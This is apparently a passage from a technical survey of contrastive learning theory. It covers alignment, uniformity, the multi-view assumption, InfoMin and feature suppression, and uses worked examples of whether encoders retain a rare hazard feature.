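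Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and the most accurate ones had low values of both losses. When they continued training an encoder that had been trained at a badly chosen temperature, improving only one of the two properties lowered accuracy, while improving both raised it. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the properties directly. Training on the two losses alone, without InfoNCE, gave mixed results. The table shows the best accuracy for each approach, in percent.

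| Task | InfoNCE-type loss | Alignment and uniformity only |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | 80.46 | 81.15 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.80 | 74.60 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 67.5 | 67.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.51 | 73.76 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 83.86 | 80.95 |

The two losses did as well or better on images but about 3 to 4 points worse on text. The text method used a different encoder for each sentence in a pair and normalised the codes only at evaluation, so it fitted the theory less closely.

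Uniformity favours keeping any shared feature that spreads the codes out. Suppose both views reveal the topic and the hazard without error and the codes lie on a circle. An encoder that keeps only the topic can use two opposite points, for a uniformity loss of −0.69. An encoder that keeps both bits can use the four corners of a square, which lowers the loss to −1.35. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, keeping both bits lowers the loss by only 0.002, so uniformity puts very little pressure on the encoder to keep a rare hazard.

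The geometry also doesn't determine which item goes to which corner. One encoder could put harmful requests on two adjacent corners of the square and harmless ones on the other two, so that a straight line separates them. Another could put harmful requests on two diagonally opposite corners and harmless ones on the other two, so that no straight line separates them. Both encoders have an alignment loss of zero and a uniformity loss of −1.35, but a linear probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones only with the first.

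In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) proved that a more general version of this problem can occur. They constructed positive pairs for which a perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform representation can still do no better than random guessing on a later task.

### Clusters created by augmentation

Zhang and colleagues say the missing factor is augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that produces the views. Photographs of two different cars may have little in common, but crops of their wheels can look much alike. Training moves the code for each wheel crop closer to the codes for other crops of the same car. Since the encoder gives similar crops similar codes, the codes for the two cars also move closer together. Chains of overlapping views can group a whole class this way without labels.

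Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, turned this idea into a numerical prediction. Their transition matrix lists the probability that augmenting item k produces view i. From it, they calculate c₁, the probability that views i and j occur as a positive pair, and c₂, the probability that they occur together when drawn independently. With n candidates, the pull from positive pairs and the push from negative pairs balance when the softmax gives the pair the probability

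P = c₁ / (c₁ + (n − 1)c₂).

In an artificial data set with three categories, the predicted probabilities ranged from 0.00087 to 0.00122, and each was within 0.00007 of the measured value. The ratio c₁/c₂ is again the density ratio, so this account and Ryu and colleagues' describe the same target. Cheng and colleagues add that the ratio comes from the data and the augmentations.

On this account, an encoder should keep distinctions that augmentation preserves and blur those that it often erases. This can merge inputs that should stay distinct. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (2025) shows random crops of a single dog photograph that look like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket, so views from different classes also overlap. If crops often cut out the one detail that makes a scene dangerous, the dangerous and harmless versions will share many views, and training will pull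 their codes together.

Cheng and colleagues also compared several loss functions while keeping the augmentations fixed, and concluded that changing only the loss has a limited effect. Recent variants mostly improved on InfoNCE by less than one percentage point. The conclusion holds for small changes to the loss, but a simplified loss without the softmax reached 63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91% for InfoNCE.

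### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu and colleagues' usable information measures how much a code improves the predictions of a chosen family of predictors 𝒱. During training of the invertible encoders, mutual information stayed constant while the information usable by a linear classifier rose.

Saying that training on pairs of half digits raises usable information describes the result but doesn't explain it, because when 𝒱 is linear, usable information measures almost exactly a linear classifier's log loss. A theory still has to explain why this training raises usable information.

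A test on videos of moving digits shows how mutual information differs from what a model can predict. When the digits moved by fixed rules, any frame determined all the others, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. Xu and colleagues measured how well a particular image model could predict one frame from another. Nearby frames were easier to predict, and these differences were enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

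Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as long as the family 𝒱 isn't too complex. For linear predictors whose inputs, outputs and weights have size at most 1, their formula guarantees with 98% confidence that the error is below 0.4 nats for 10,000 samples and below 0.04 nats for a million.

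The drawback is that the answer depends on the choice of 𝒱, which someone has to justify. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also stresses that the measure is directional, so a code may make S easy to predict even though S is little help in predicting the code. And because later processing can make hidden information usable, low usable information at one layer doesn't limit what a later layer can extract, whereas low mutual information would.

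The dependence on 𝒱 also means that a feature hidden from one type of model may not be hidden from another. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with representations designed to hide sensitive attributes such as race or gender. On three data sets, the representations usually hid the attribute well from the type of network they were trained against, but other types could extract more of it.

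## How the choice of paired views decides what is kept

Contrastive training needs no labels, but someone still has to decide how to make the pairs. Two crops of a photograph share different information than a photograph and its caption do, so training on each kind of pair produces a different encoder. The usual justification for a choice of pairs is the multi-view assumption that whatever matters for later tasks appears in both views.

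### The multi-view assumption

Let V₁ and V₂ be the two views and let T be a variable that some later task has to predict. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, state the assumption as

I(V₁;T|V₂) ≤ ε

for some small ε. In words, V₁ tells almost nothing more about T to someone who already has V₂. They credit the assumption to a 2008 paper by Sridharan and Kakade.

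If the assumption holds, an encoder can preserve nearly everything a task needs without ever seeing T. Suppose the code Z₁ is sufficient for the second view, so that it keeps everything in V₁ that helps to predict V₂. Tsai and colleagues prove that

I(Z₁;T) ≥ I(V₁;T) − ε.

The encoder keeps everything its input shares with V₂, so any information about T that it drops must be missing from V₂. The assumption limits such information to ε.

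The assumption can fail when an augmentation is drastic. Tsai and colleagues give the example of noise so heavy that it hides the object in one view. The language model BERT learns to predict masked words from the words around them, so its two views are the masked and unmasked words. If the mask covers too much of a sentence, the two views may contain different information about a later task.

A less obvious problem is that the assumption compares the views only with each other. If augmentation removes all information about T from both views, I(V₁;T|V₂) is zero and the assumption holds. But I(V₁;T) is also zero, so V₁ has no information about T to preserve. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) therefore also requires each augmented view to hold as much information about the target as the original image does.

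### The second view as the bottleneck's target

Federici and colleagues use the second view to decide which information to discard. They train the encoder of the first view to minimise

I(Z₁;V₁|V₂) − λ I(Z₁;V₂).

The first term is the information that Z₁ holds about V₁ and that V₂ could not supply. Because Z₁ depends only on V₁, that term equals I(V₁;Z₁) − I(Z₁;V₂), so the whole objective is

I(V₁;Z₁) − (1 + λ) I(Z₁;V₂).

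This objective is the information bottleneck with V₁ as the input, V₂ as the target and β = 1 + λ. If the views share only the information in a label, it acts like a bottleneck trained on that label, but doesn't need the labels. If the views are identical, the encoder cannot safely discard anything, and the objective becomes InfoMax.

Whoever designs the views therefore decides what counts as relevant, much as an annotator does by choosing the labels. Tian, Sun and colleagues make the same comparison in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020). They note that their own views have some bias even though they use no labels, because the colour scheme used to split an image can hide or reveal different properties.

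### A warning mark that crops often miss

Suppose every picture in a training set shows a container with one of eight shapes, one of four colours and one of two warning marks, a cross for dangerous contents or a tick for harmless ones. The options for each feature are equally common and the features are independent, so the shape has 3 bits of entropy, the colour 2 and the mark 1. To make a view, the designer recolours the picture at random and crops it. Every crop shows the shape, but each crop independently has a 50% chance of including the mark. The table gives the information about each feature, in bits.

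| Feature | In the original picture | In one view | Shared by the two views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Colour | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning mark | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two crops share the mark's one bit only when both show it, which happens one time in four, so they share 0.25 bits on average. The shared amount falls quickly as crops miss the mark more often. If each crop showed it one time in ten, a view would hold 0.1 bits about the mark, but two views would share only 0.01. The 0.25 figure also depends on harmless containers having a mark of their own. If they had none, a crop without a cross could mean either that the contents were harmless or that the crop missed the cross, and the views would share only 0.07 bits.

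When the task is to predict the mark, ε is 0.25 bits, because the first crop adds 0.5 bits whenever the second crop does not include the mark. Tsai and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees that a sufficient code keeps at least 0.25 bits of the one bit in the original picture.

An encoder that also has to compress might keep none of it. With the second view as the target, the shape enters the bottleneck's code as soon as β passes 1, and the colour never enters. Under the rule from Wu and colleagues, the threshold for the mark is 1 divided by the largest ratio of a shift in the target's distribution to the shift in the input's distribution that produces it. Seeing a cross, which appears in a quarter of first crops, shifts the distribution of the first view by log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It also raises the chance of a cross in the second crop from 25% to 50% and rules out a tick, which shifts the target's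 distribution by 0.5 bits. The ratio is 0.25, and no other shift gives a higher one, so the mark enters only when β passes 4. For β between 1 and 4, the best code keeps the shape perfectly and holds no information about the danger.

### The InfoMin principle

Tian and colleagues asked how much two views should share. They describe three regimes for a task with label Y:

- With *missing information*, the views share less than the task needs, I(V₁;V₂) < I(X;Y), and performance suffers.
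- At the *sweet spot*, the views share all the information the task needs and nothing else.
- With *excess noise*, the views also share details irrelevant to the task, which can make the classifier generalise worse.

The InfoMin principle is to choose views that share all the information relevant to the task and nothing else. Formally, the best views minimise I(V₁;V₂) subject to I(V₁;Y) = I(V₂;Y) = I(X;Y). Under this constraint, each view alone contains all the information the picture X has about Y, so the views must share at least I(X;Y), and the best views share exactly that. A minimal sufficient code of either view is then also a minimal sufficient code for the task.

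The proposition requires the designer to know the task in advance. In the container example, if the task is to name only the shape, the best crops never include the warning mark and share 3 bits. If the task is to name both the shape and the danger, every crop has to include the mark, and the crops share 4 bits. Following InfoMin for the first task would therefore remove the information about danger needed for the second.

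Two views can also share enough information in total but too little of the relevant kind. The original crops share 3.25 bits, far more than the one bit needed to predict the danger, but only 0.25 bits of that concern the mark.

### Experiments that change only the views

Tian and colleagues varied the shared information by cutting pairs of 64 × 64-pixel patches from high-resolution photographs and changing the distance between them. The second patch was offset from the first by the same number of pixels to the right and down, from 64 to 384. They trained a small network on the pairs, then tested a linear classifier on its frozen codes for STL-10 and CIFAR-10 images. As the offset grew, the InfoNCE estimate of the patches' mutual information fell, while accuracy rose to a peak at 128 pixels on both datasets and then fell. Patches close together share incidental detail such as texture, while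 distant ones may show different objects.

Another test shows that accuracy depends on more than how much information the two views share. The first view was a blurred photograph and the second was the fine detail that the blur removed. On STL-10, the estimated mutual information was highest at a blur setting of 0.7 and fell on either side. Accuracy kept improving above 0.7 until the setting reached 1.0, but only got worse below 0.7.

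The clearest evidence comes from videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph. The first view was the opening ten frames. The second was a single image that shared one property with a later frame, either the digit, its position or the background, with the other two chosen at random. The table shows the error of linear classifiers and predictors in recovering each property from the resulting codes. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%.

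| What the views shared | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Training with labels, for comparison | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

The videos stayed the same and only the pairing changed, so the pairing caused the differences. When the views shared only the background, the code was almost useless for identifying the digit. But what the views share doesn't exactly determine what the encoder keeps. The encoder trained on position still kept enough information to identify 42% of digits, probably because a network has to detect a digit's strokes to locate it. And when the views shared several properties, some of those properties were nearly lost, so sharing a property isn't enough to preserve it.

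Tian and colleagues also trained a network to create the views by learning a new way to split an image's colours into two parts. Without labels, the network usually removed too much shared information and gave unstable results. When it also had to keep each part useful for classifying 5,000 labelled images, accuracy on STL-10 rose from 81.5% with the original red, green and blue channels to 86.0%. With a colour scheme that already separated brightness from colour, accuracy rose only from 86.6% to 87.0%. The labels specified the task the views had to serve, which the InfoMin proposition assumes is known.

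### Separating content from style

Under stronger assumptions, contrastive learning provably keeps everything that augmentation leaves fixed and discards everything that it changes. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, suppose that an image comes from a list of hidden variables, such as an object's shape and the colour of the light. Augmentation never changes the variables called content and may change those called style. Their theorem assumes the following:

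- A smooth, invertible function turns the hidden variables into the image, so the image reveals all of them.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of values is possible.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can move freely within some range.
- The encoder's output has as many coordinates as there are content variables.

The encoder then minimises the average squared distance between the codes of the two views, minus the entropy of the code. At the optimum, the code is an invertible function of the content, so it holds all the information about content and nothing else about the image. A code that depends only on content is identical in both views, whereas dependence on a style variable would sometimes make the two codes differ. Including all the content gives the code the highest entropy. Wang and Isola showed that InfoNCE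 approximates this objective when the number of negatives is very large.

The theorem allows content and style to depend on each other, which earlier theorems of this kind did not. In simulations with five content and five style variables, the codes explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. They explained only 7% of the variation in style when the variables were independent and all the style variables changed, but 80% in the setting where style also depended on content. Even when an encoder discards style, much of the style can therefore still be predicted from the code, because content predicts style.

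Real augmentations fit the assumptions less well. In computer-generated scenes with seven kinds of object, cropping and colour distortion left the kind of object unchanged, so it counts as content under the theorem. When the two were combined, using small crops, a linear classifier identified the kind of object perfectly. It scored 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 0.14, about chance level, with small crops alone. von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the encoder used shortcuts. For example, colour distortion creates combinations of colours that the hidden variables of these scenes could not produce.

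The theorem does not cover the warning mark, because the mark has only two values and a crop can hide it. In practice, designers choose augmentations by intuition, and that choice fixes what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise keeping this in mind in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging. The theorem would also not cover a small lesion that crops often miss.

### When a later task needs what only one view shows

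No single choice of views suits every task. In *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) give the example of a video and its soundtrack, which share enough information to identify who is speaking but not to track a moving object. They argue that a minimal sufficient representation of the first view loses I(V₁;T|V₂), all the task information found in that view but not in the other.

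Their theorem also assumes that a minimal code can drop everything the views don't share. The warning mark is a counterexample. According to the theorem, the minimal sufficient code would keep 0.25 of the 0.5 bits that a crop holds about the mark. It keeps all 0.5, because a cross in one crop always helps to predict the other, even when the other doesn't show the mark. The argument still holds when the unshared information is separate from the rest, like the movement of a silent object in the video.

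The later tasks are unknown during training, so Wang and colleagues add a reward for keeping information about the input in general. In one version, the model must reconstruct each view from its code. The table shows how this changed SimCLR's accuracy, in percent, when a linear classifier used its frozen codes.

| Images used for training | Images used for testing | SimCLR | SimCLR with reconstruction |
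|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.76 | 85.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.81 | 54.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 92.41 | 95.84 |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 78.74 | 79.21 |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 80.25 | 94.73 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.01 | 61.60 |
| ImageNet | Traffic signs | 95.27 | 96.47 |

Rewarding reconstruction made little difference to accuracy on the kind of images used for training but raised it on new kinds, as one would expect if SimCLR had discarded details that only the new tasks needed. Training SimCLR for longer without this reward lowered its average accuracy on the new kinds. But accuracy doesn't show which information reconstruction restored, and the gains were much smaller after training on ImageNet. Too large a reward reduced accuracy, probably because the codes filled up with irrelevant detail.

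### What image–text training leaves in place

In *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) found that image encoders often keep details of a photograph that its caption leaves out. For example, an encoder may keep a dog's colour even if the captions never mention it, although one might expect it to drop a feature that the two views don't share.

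One study used computer-generated images, each paired with a list of its properties instead of a caption. It removed one property from all the lists, trained both encoders with InfoNCE, and used a linear classifier to measure how much the image codes reduced uncertainty about the missing property. The codes reduced it by at least 69% for object colour on one data set and at least 54% on another. For shape, the minimum reduction ranged from 9% to 77% across three data sets.

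The amount of information that remained also depended on the network and its settings. A convolutional encoder kept 8% to 16% of the information about location, while a vision transformer, which compares all parts of an image with one another, kept 1% to 3%. Deeper encoders and those trained at a higher temperature tended to keep less unshared information.

Almudévar and colleagues regard the leftover information as a problem because it makes the codes of an image and its caption differ. They add a penalty to InfoNCE, λ (β in their notation) times the average squared distance between the two codes. They derive the penalty from an expression they present as an upper limit on I(Z₁;V₁), but it cannot be one. If both encoders always produced identical codes, the penalty would be zero, although the codes could still hold plenty of information about the image. The expression does limit I(Z₁;V₁|V₂),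 the part that only the image supplies. Federici and colleagues had used it that way, and this is the quantity the penalty is supposed to reduce.

In a test on image captioning, a penalty with λ = 0.1 raised CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, from 91.7 to 93.0. The share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first fell from 64.2% to 63.0%. At λ = 0.3, CIDEr was 90.5 and the share was 59.6%, both lower than without the penalty, which suggests that the codes had also lost information the captions needed. In the computer-generated images, the penalty worked less well when the temperature could change during training. Training lowered the temperature more at higher values of λ, and at the highest values about as much unshared information remained as without any penalty.

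### Why both findings can hold

Wang and colleagues conclude that contrastive codes are already close to minimal, while Almudévar and colleagues find plenty of unshared information in them. Both findings are possible because maximising I(Z₁;Z₂) neither rewards nor penalises unshared information. In the container example, adding each view's random colour to a code that keeps the shape and any visible mark leaves I(Z₁;Z₂) at 3.25 bits, so whether the colour stays depends on other parts of the training.

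Some of those parts favour removing information that the views don't share. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun point out that reducing this unshared variation can make an encoder's code easier to predict from the other view. When the critic measures cosine similarity, encoding random colours also makes true partners less similar. Other parts favour keeping the unshared information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that when the code had more coordinates than there were content variables, the encoder used the spare coordinates for some of the style, since this raised the entropy.

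The two studies also measured different things. To test whether SimCLR's codes were minimal, Wang and colleagues added penalties on unshared information and found that accuracy barely changed. On flowers, for example, one penalty moved it from 42.81% to 43.22%. But they chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the training images, which may have favoured a weak one. Accuracy can also stay the same when a code loses information the classifier doesn't use. Almudévar and colleagues directly tested whether a particular property was missing, which is better evidence about what the codes contain. Unlike SimCLR, they used separate encoders for two kinds of data.

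An image encoder may still represent a hazard that is visible in the photographs but never mentioned in the captions. But the contrastive objective does not require the encoder to keep that information, and a deeper network, a higher temperature or a penalty meant to improve captions could remove it.

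## Why features shared by both views can still be lost

Training doesn't reward an encoder for keeping a feature that only one view shows, but the encoder can also lose a feature that both views show perfectly. In Tian and colleagues' videos of moving digits, the code kept almost no information about some properties when the views shared several at once. This is feature suppression, in which an encoder fails to learn one predictive feature because others are enough to solve the training task.

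### Two encoders with the same lowest loss

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formally define feature suppression in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*. In their setup, several independent features, such as colour and shape, determine an image, and an encoder maps the image to a code Z, a vector of length one. The encoder suppresses a feature S if Z has the same distribution whatever value S takes, so I(Z;S) = 0. It distinguishes S if different values of S never produce the same code, so Z determines S exactly. Many encoders fall between these two cases.

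Their first proposition states that, for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. The proof assumes the following:

- There are at least two features, all independent, and each has a uniform distribution over a sphere of the same dimension as the code's.
- Different feature values always produce different images.
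- Augmentation sometimes leaves an image unchanged and never makes views of different items identical.
- The number of negatives is infinite, and the encoder can be practically any function.

An encoder that outputs only the colour gives both views of an item the same code, so alignment is perfect. Colours cover the sphere evenly, so the codes do too, and uniformity is perfect. By Wang and Isola's theorem, no encoder can have a lower loss. The same argument applies to an encoder that outputs only the shape, so an encoder can reach the minimum loss whether it suppresses shape or distinguishes it.

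The tie arises because one feature fills the whole sphere, which a yes-or-no feature cannot do. When the topic and hazard bits were placed on a circle, keeping both gave a lower uniformity loss than keeping the topic alone. So although the proposition proves that a representation can reach the lowest loss without keeping every shared feature, it doesn't prove that dropping a binary hazard feature leaves the InfoNCE loss unchanged. With batches of ordinary size, the difference in loss can still be very small.

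### Sixteen shared bits and 255 wrong candidates

Suppose the two views share 16 independent fair bits that have nothing to do with the hazard, and the encoder keeps all of them. In a batch of 256, each item has one true partner and 255 wrong candidates. A wrong candidate matches the partner on all 16 bits with probability 1/65,536, so the expected number of false matches is 255/65,536, or about 0.004 per item. The 16 bits almost always identify the partner, so a further feature helps only when there is a false match.

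The table gives the lowest loss any critic could reach in a batch of 256 and how much that loss would fall if the code kept one more fair bit.

| Shared bits already in the code | Expected false matches | Lowest loss (bits) | Gain from one more bit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9 | 4.04 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the extra bit barely changes the loss. If the extra feature is a hazard present in one request in a thousand, the gain is about 0.000008 bits, because two requests rarely differ in it. A larger batch would help, but each shared bit already in the code doubles the batch size needed to keep the same number of false matches.

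In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested this by adding channels of random bits to ordinary images. Augmentation changed the picture but not the bits, so the two views always shared them. Adding a few bits made a linear classifier much worse at recognising the picture from the code. On CIFAR-10, the code stopped reflecting the picture at all before the number of added bits reached 15. The result was the same with other contrastive losses and batch sizes. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was far less affected.

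A large object can also suppress the features of a small one. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR on images that each contained two handwritten digits. When both digits were 20 pixels wide, a linear classifier on the learned representation identified digits of that size with 98.7% accuracy. When the second digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% from an untrained network. A network trained with labels still reached 99.0%, so the small digit could still be learned. A small warning sign beside a large vehicle could plausibly be lost from a representation in the same way.

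### Lower loss with worse readings

Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on computer-generated images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They left out the augmentations that alter colour, so both views of an image always shared the same colour. The encoders differed in their temperature and in how strongly training favoured difficult negatives. When an encoder had a lower InfoNCE loss, a linear classifier tended to make fewer errors predicting colour from its representation, but more errors predicting shape or texture.

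Seven more encoders, trained on photographs with copies of a handwritten digit pasted over them, gave a similar result. Encoders with a lower loss made the digit easier to identify and the object in the photograph harder to recognise. Colour and digits are the easy features in these experiments. A linear classifier can read colour well even from an encoder with random weights.

Wang and Isola found that encoders with better alignment and uniformity were more accurate, and these results limit how far that finding extends. But the correlations probably exaggerate the conflict. Robinson and colleagues calculated every encoder's loss at a temperature of 0.5, regardless of its training temperature. This favours encoders trained at 0.5, a high temperature that also favours colour. The comparison with untrained encoders is more convincing. In the easiest settings, a linear classifier recognised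 the photographed objects less well from a trained encoder's features than from an untrained encoder's.

### Why harder negatives change which feature is lost

Each wrong candidate pushes on the code in proportion to exp(similarity/τ), where τ is the temperature. Suppose an encoder relies on colour, and one of the 255 wrong candidates has the same colour as the item, giving it a similarity of 0.9 to the item, while the other 254 have a similarity of 0. The candidate with the matching colour supplies about 2% of the total push at a temperature of 0.5, 26% at 0.2, and practically all of it at 0.05. Colour cannot separate this candidate from the true partner, so a low temperature pushes the encoder towards another difference, such as shape. Choosing difficult negatives more often has much the same effect.

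In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, both changes made shape and texture easier to read from the codes but made colour harder to read. Their second proposition explains why colour became harder to read. It keeps the assumptions of the first but gives the item, its partner and all the wrong candidates the same colour. Every encoder that minimises the loss then suppresses colour, because it must spread the codes of red images evenly over the sphere and do the same for blue images, so a code gives no information about colour. In real training, the two changes only make such comparisons more common, so they usually weaken the encoding of colour without removing it.

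The choice of negatives could therefore determine whether the encoder keeps information about a hazard. If the negatives resemble the item in everything except the hazard, the encoder has to use the hazard to find the item's partner. But if every batch contains only harmful requests or only harmless ones, the hazard doesn't help distinguish the partner from the negatives, so the encoder can discard that information.

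### Simplicity bias and class collapse

The first proposition does not determine which of the equally good encoders training will find. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute the outcome to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to settle on simple solutions. They analyse a linear encoder with a contrastive loss related to InfoNCE and treat the solution with the smallest weights as the simplest.

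Contrastive learning can lose features through class collapse or feature suppression. Class collapse affects supervised contrastive learning, in which any two items with the same label form a positive pair. The encoder stops distinguishing subclasses, such as fluffy and smooth-haired dogs, and could likewise merge harmful and harmless questions that share the label "chemistry". Feature suppression affects training without labels, when irrelevant features that easily tell items apart, such as the background, crowd out a feature that matters. The encoder could lose the hazard in a question because the wording is already enough to match the question with its partner.

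In both cases, Xue and colleagues prove that some of the encoders with the lowest loss keep the feature, but the one with the smallest weights loses it. They describe two sets of conditions for feature suppression. In one, the code has too few coordinates for all the features, and the smallest-weight encoder keeps those that vary the most. In the other, augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but leaves the irrelevant ones intact, and there are so many irrelevant features that each training item has its own. The smallest-weight encoder then drops the class feature no matter how many coordinates the code has.

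They also found that an encoder can learn a distinction and later lose it. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 using 20 broad classes as labels, then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the 100 finer classes from its codes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. A test early in training could therefore show that the codes distinguish the hazard, even if the fully trained encoder's codes do not.

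This account assumes that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights for this kind of loss, which Xue and colleagues conjecture but nobody has proved. The network's design also affects which features count as simple. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on labelled images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Networks with ReLU units relied mostly on the digit, but a different activation function could make them rely more on either part.

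Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network trained with labels adopts a complex feature once the total improvement in prediction over the training data exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the feature. If the same trade-off applied to contrastive training, and the code already held 16 bits, a million items would justify about 1,900 bits of extra complexity to add a hazard bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the hazard appeared in only one item in a thousand, they would justify about 8 bits.

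### Implicit feature modification and staged training

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification, which makes the matching task harder by changing the codes instead of the images. The method moves the true partner's code away from the item's code and the wrong candidates' codes towards it, which weakens the features the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. This is done by subtracting ε/τ from the partner's score and adding ε/τ to every other score, where ε sets the strength of the change. Training uses the average of the ordinary and modified losses, so the encoder still benefits from the features it has already learned.

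Since every wrong candidate's score rises by the same amount, the modified loss equals the ordinary loss with each wrong candidate counted exp(2ε/τ) times. With ε = 0.1, each wrong candidate counts about 1.5 times at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55 times at 0.05. The method can therefore magnify the effect of an existing false match but cannot create one.

On the images of coloured shapes, the method made all three features easier to read at each of three temperatures. On the photographs with pasted digits, it improved object recognition only slightly, without harming digit recognition. Accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the codes explained a larger share of the variation in one breathing measure, up from 0.566 to 0.615, but some gains on the other measures were not statistically significant.

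In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) train encoders in stages. They train the first in the usual way and sort its codes into clusters. Items in the same cluster tend to share the features that the encoder relies on. They then train another encoder, drawing each item's negatives from its own cluster, so those features no longer distinguish the item's partner from its negatives. After several rounds, they concatenate the codes from all the encoders. Each later encoder may lose the features that earlier ones used, by Robinson and colleagues' second proposition, but the concatenated code still contains them.

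The table shows a linear classifier's accuracy, in percent, at reading various features. In the last two rows, each image combined a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in an extra channel.

| Feature | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape | 81 | 99 | 100 |
| Whether a face is smiling | 75 | 70 | 79 |
| Object in the photograph | 29 | 11 | 87 |
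| Digit | 98 | 99 | 99 |

Implicit feature modification recovered shape but left accuracy on the photograph at about chance, possibly because the digit already separated the candidates too well. Staged training recovered both features, but the comparison with SimCLR favours it because it trained three encoders for 200 passes through the data each, while SimCLR trained one encoder for 200 passes. The designer also has little control over which feature staged training learns next. When Zhang and colleagues used only two clusters per stage, the encoders did not capture the photograph for several stages and then abruptly switched to it.

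Xue and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was a wider network, which also has a larger code. On CIFAR-100 images with one random bit added, widening the network 32-fold raised accuracy on the broad classes from 23.5% to 57.4%. Some of this gain may come from the network's greater capacity, and a larger code did not solve the problem on digit images with 15 random bits. The second remedy combined a contrastive loss that uses labels with one that does not. On digits with random bits, this raised accuracy from 61.2%, the result of training without labels, to 79.4%. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, it raised accuracy on the finer classes from 26.1%, the result of training on the broad labels alone, to 41.4%. This remedy would protect a hazard from suppression only if the labels distinguished it.

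### Image–text and audio–text models

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave each photograph a unique number, overlaid it on the image and added it to the end of the captions. Models trained on these pairs matched images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present. Without the numbers, a small model trained from scratch scored zero, and a fine-tuned CLIP model did worse than before fine-tuning. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little harm, so the numbers weren't simply hiding the content. The researchers also tried implicit feature modification and a loss that made the model reconstruct captions, but each solved only part of the problem.

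Zhang and colleagues applied staged training to existing CLIP models and tested them on MMVP, a benchmark of 135 pairs of images that CLIP represents as nearly identical despite visible differences. In one pair, a rabbit faces left in one image and right in the other. The larger model's score rose from 27 pairs (20.0%) to 44 (32.6%), but on the 15 pairs that test orientation and direction, it fell from four to one. The main comparison doesn't include a model given the same extra training with ordinary negatives, so part of the gain may come from the additional data. Suppression also may not be the cause of low MMVP scores, because captions may rarely mention which way a rabbit faces.

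The benchmark remains difficult for some newer models. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports 39.3% for SigLIP, another image–text model, and 41.5% after further training. The gain is three pairs, which is within the variation between training runs.

More detailed captions don't necessarily help. According to *SuperCLIP* (2025), replacing all the original captions with rewritten ones lowered CLIP's performance. Rare concepts are especially hard to learn, because a batch seldom contains two examples that differ in the relevant way. To address this, *SuperCLIP* adds a loss that trains the image encoder to predict the caption's words.

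The most direct test of why captions can fail used an audio–text model. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) added a large amount of speech to the model's training data. Accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13% to 89%, but accuracy at recognising emotion in speech fell from 35% to 21%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter did not change emotion recognition. The captions also described the scene, such as ducks or a train, so the model could find the right clip without using the emotion or vocal sound.

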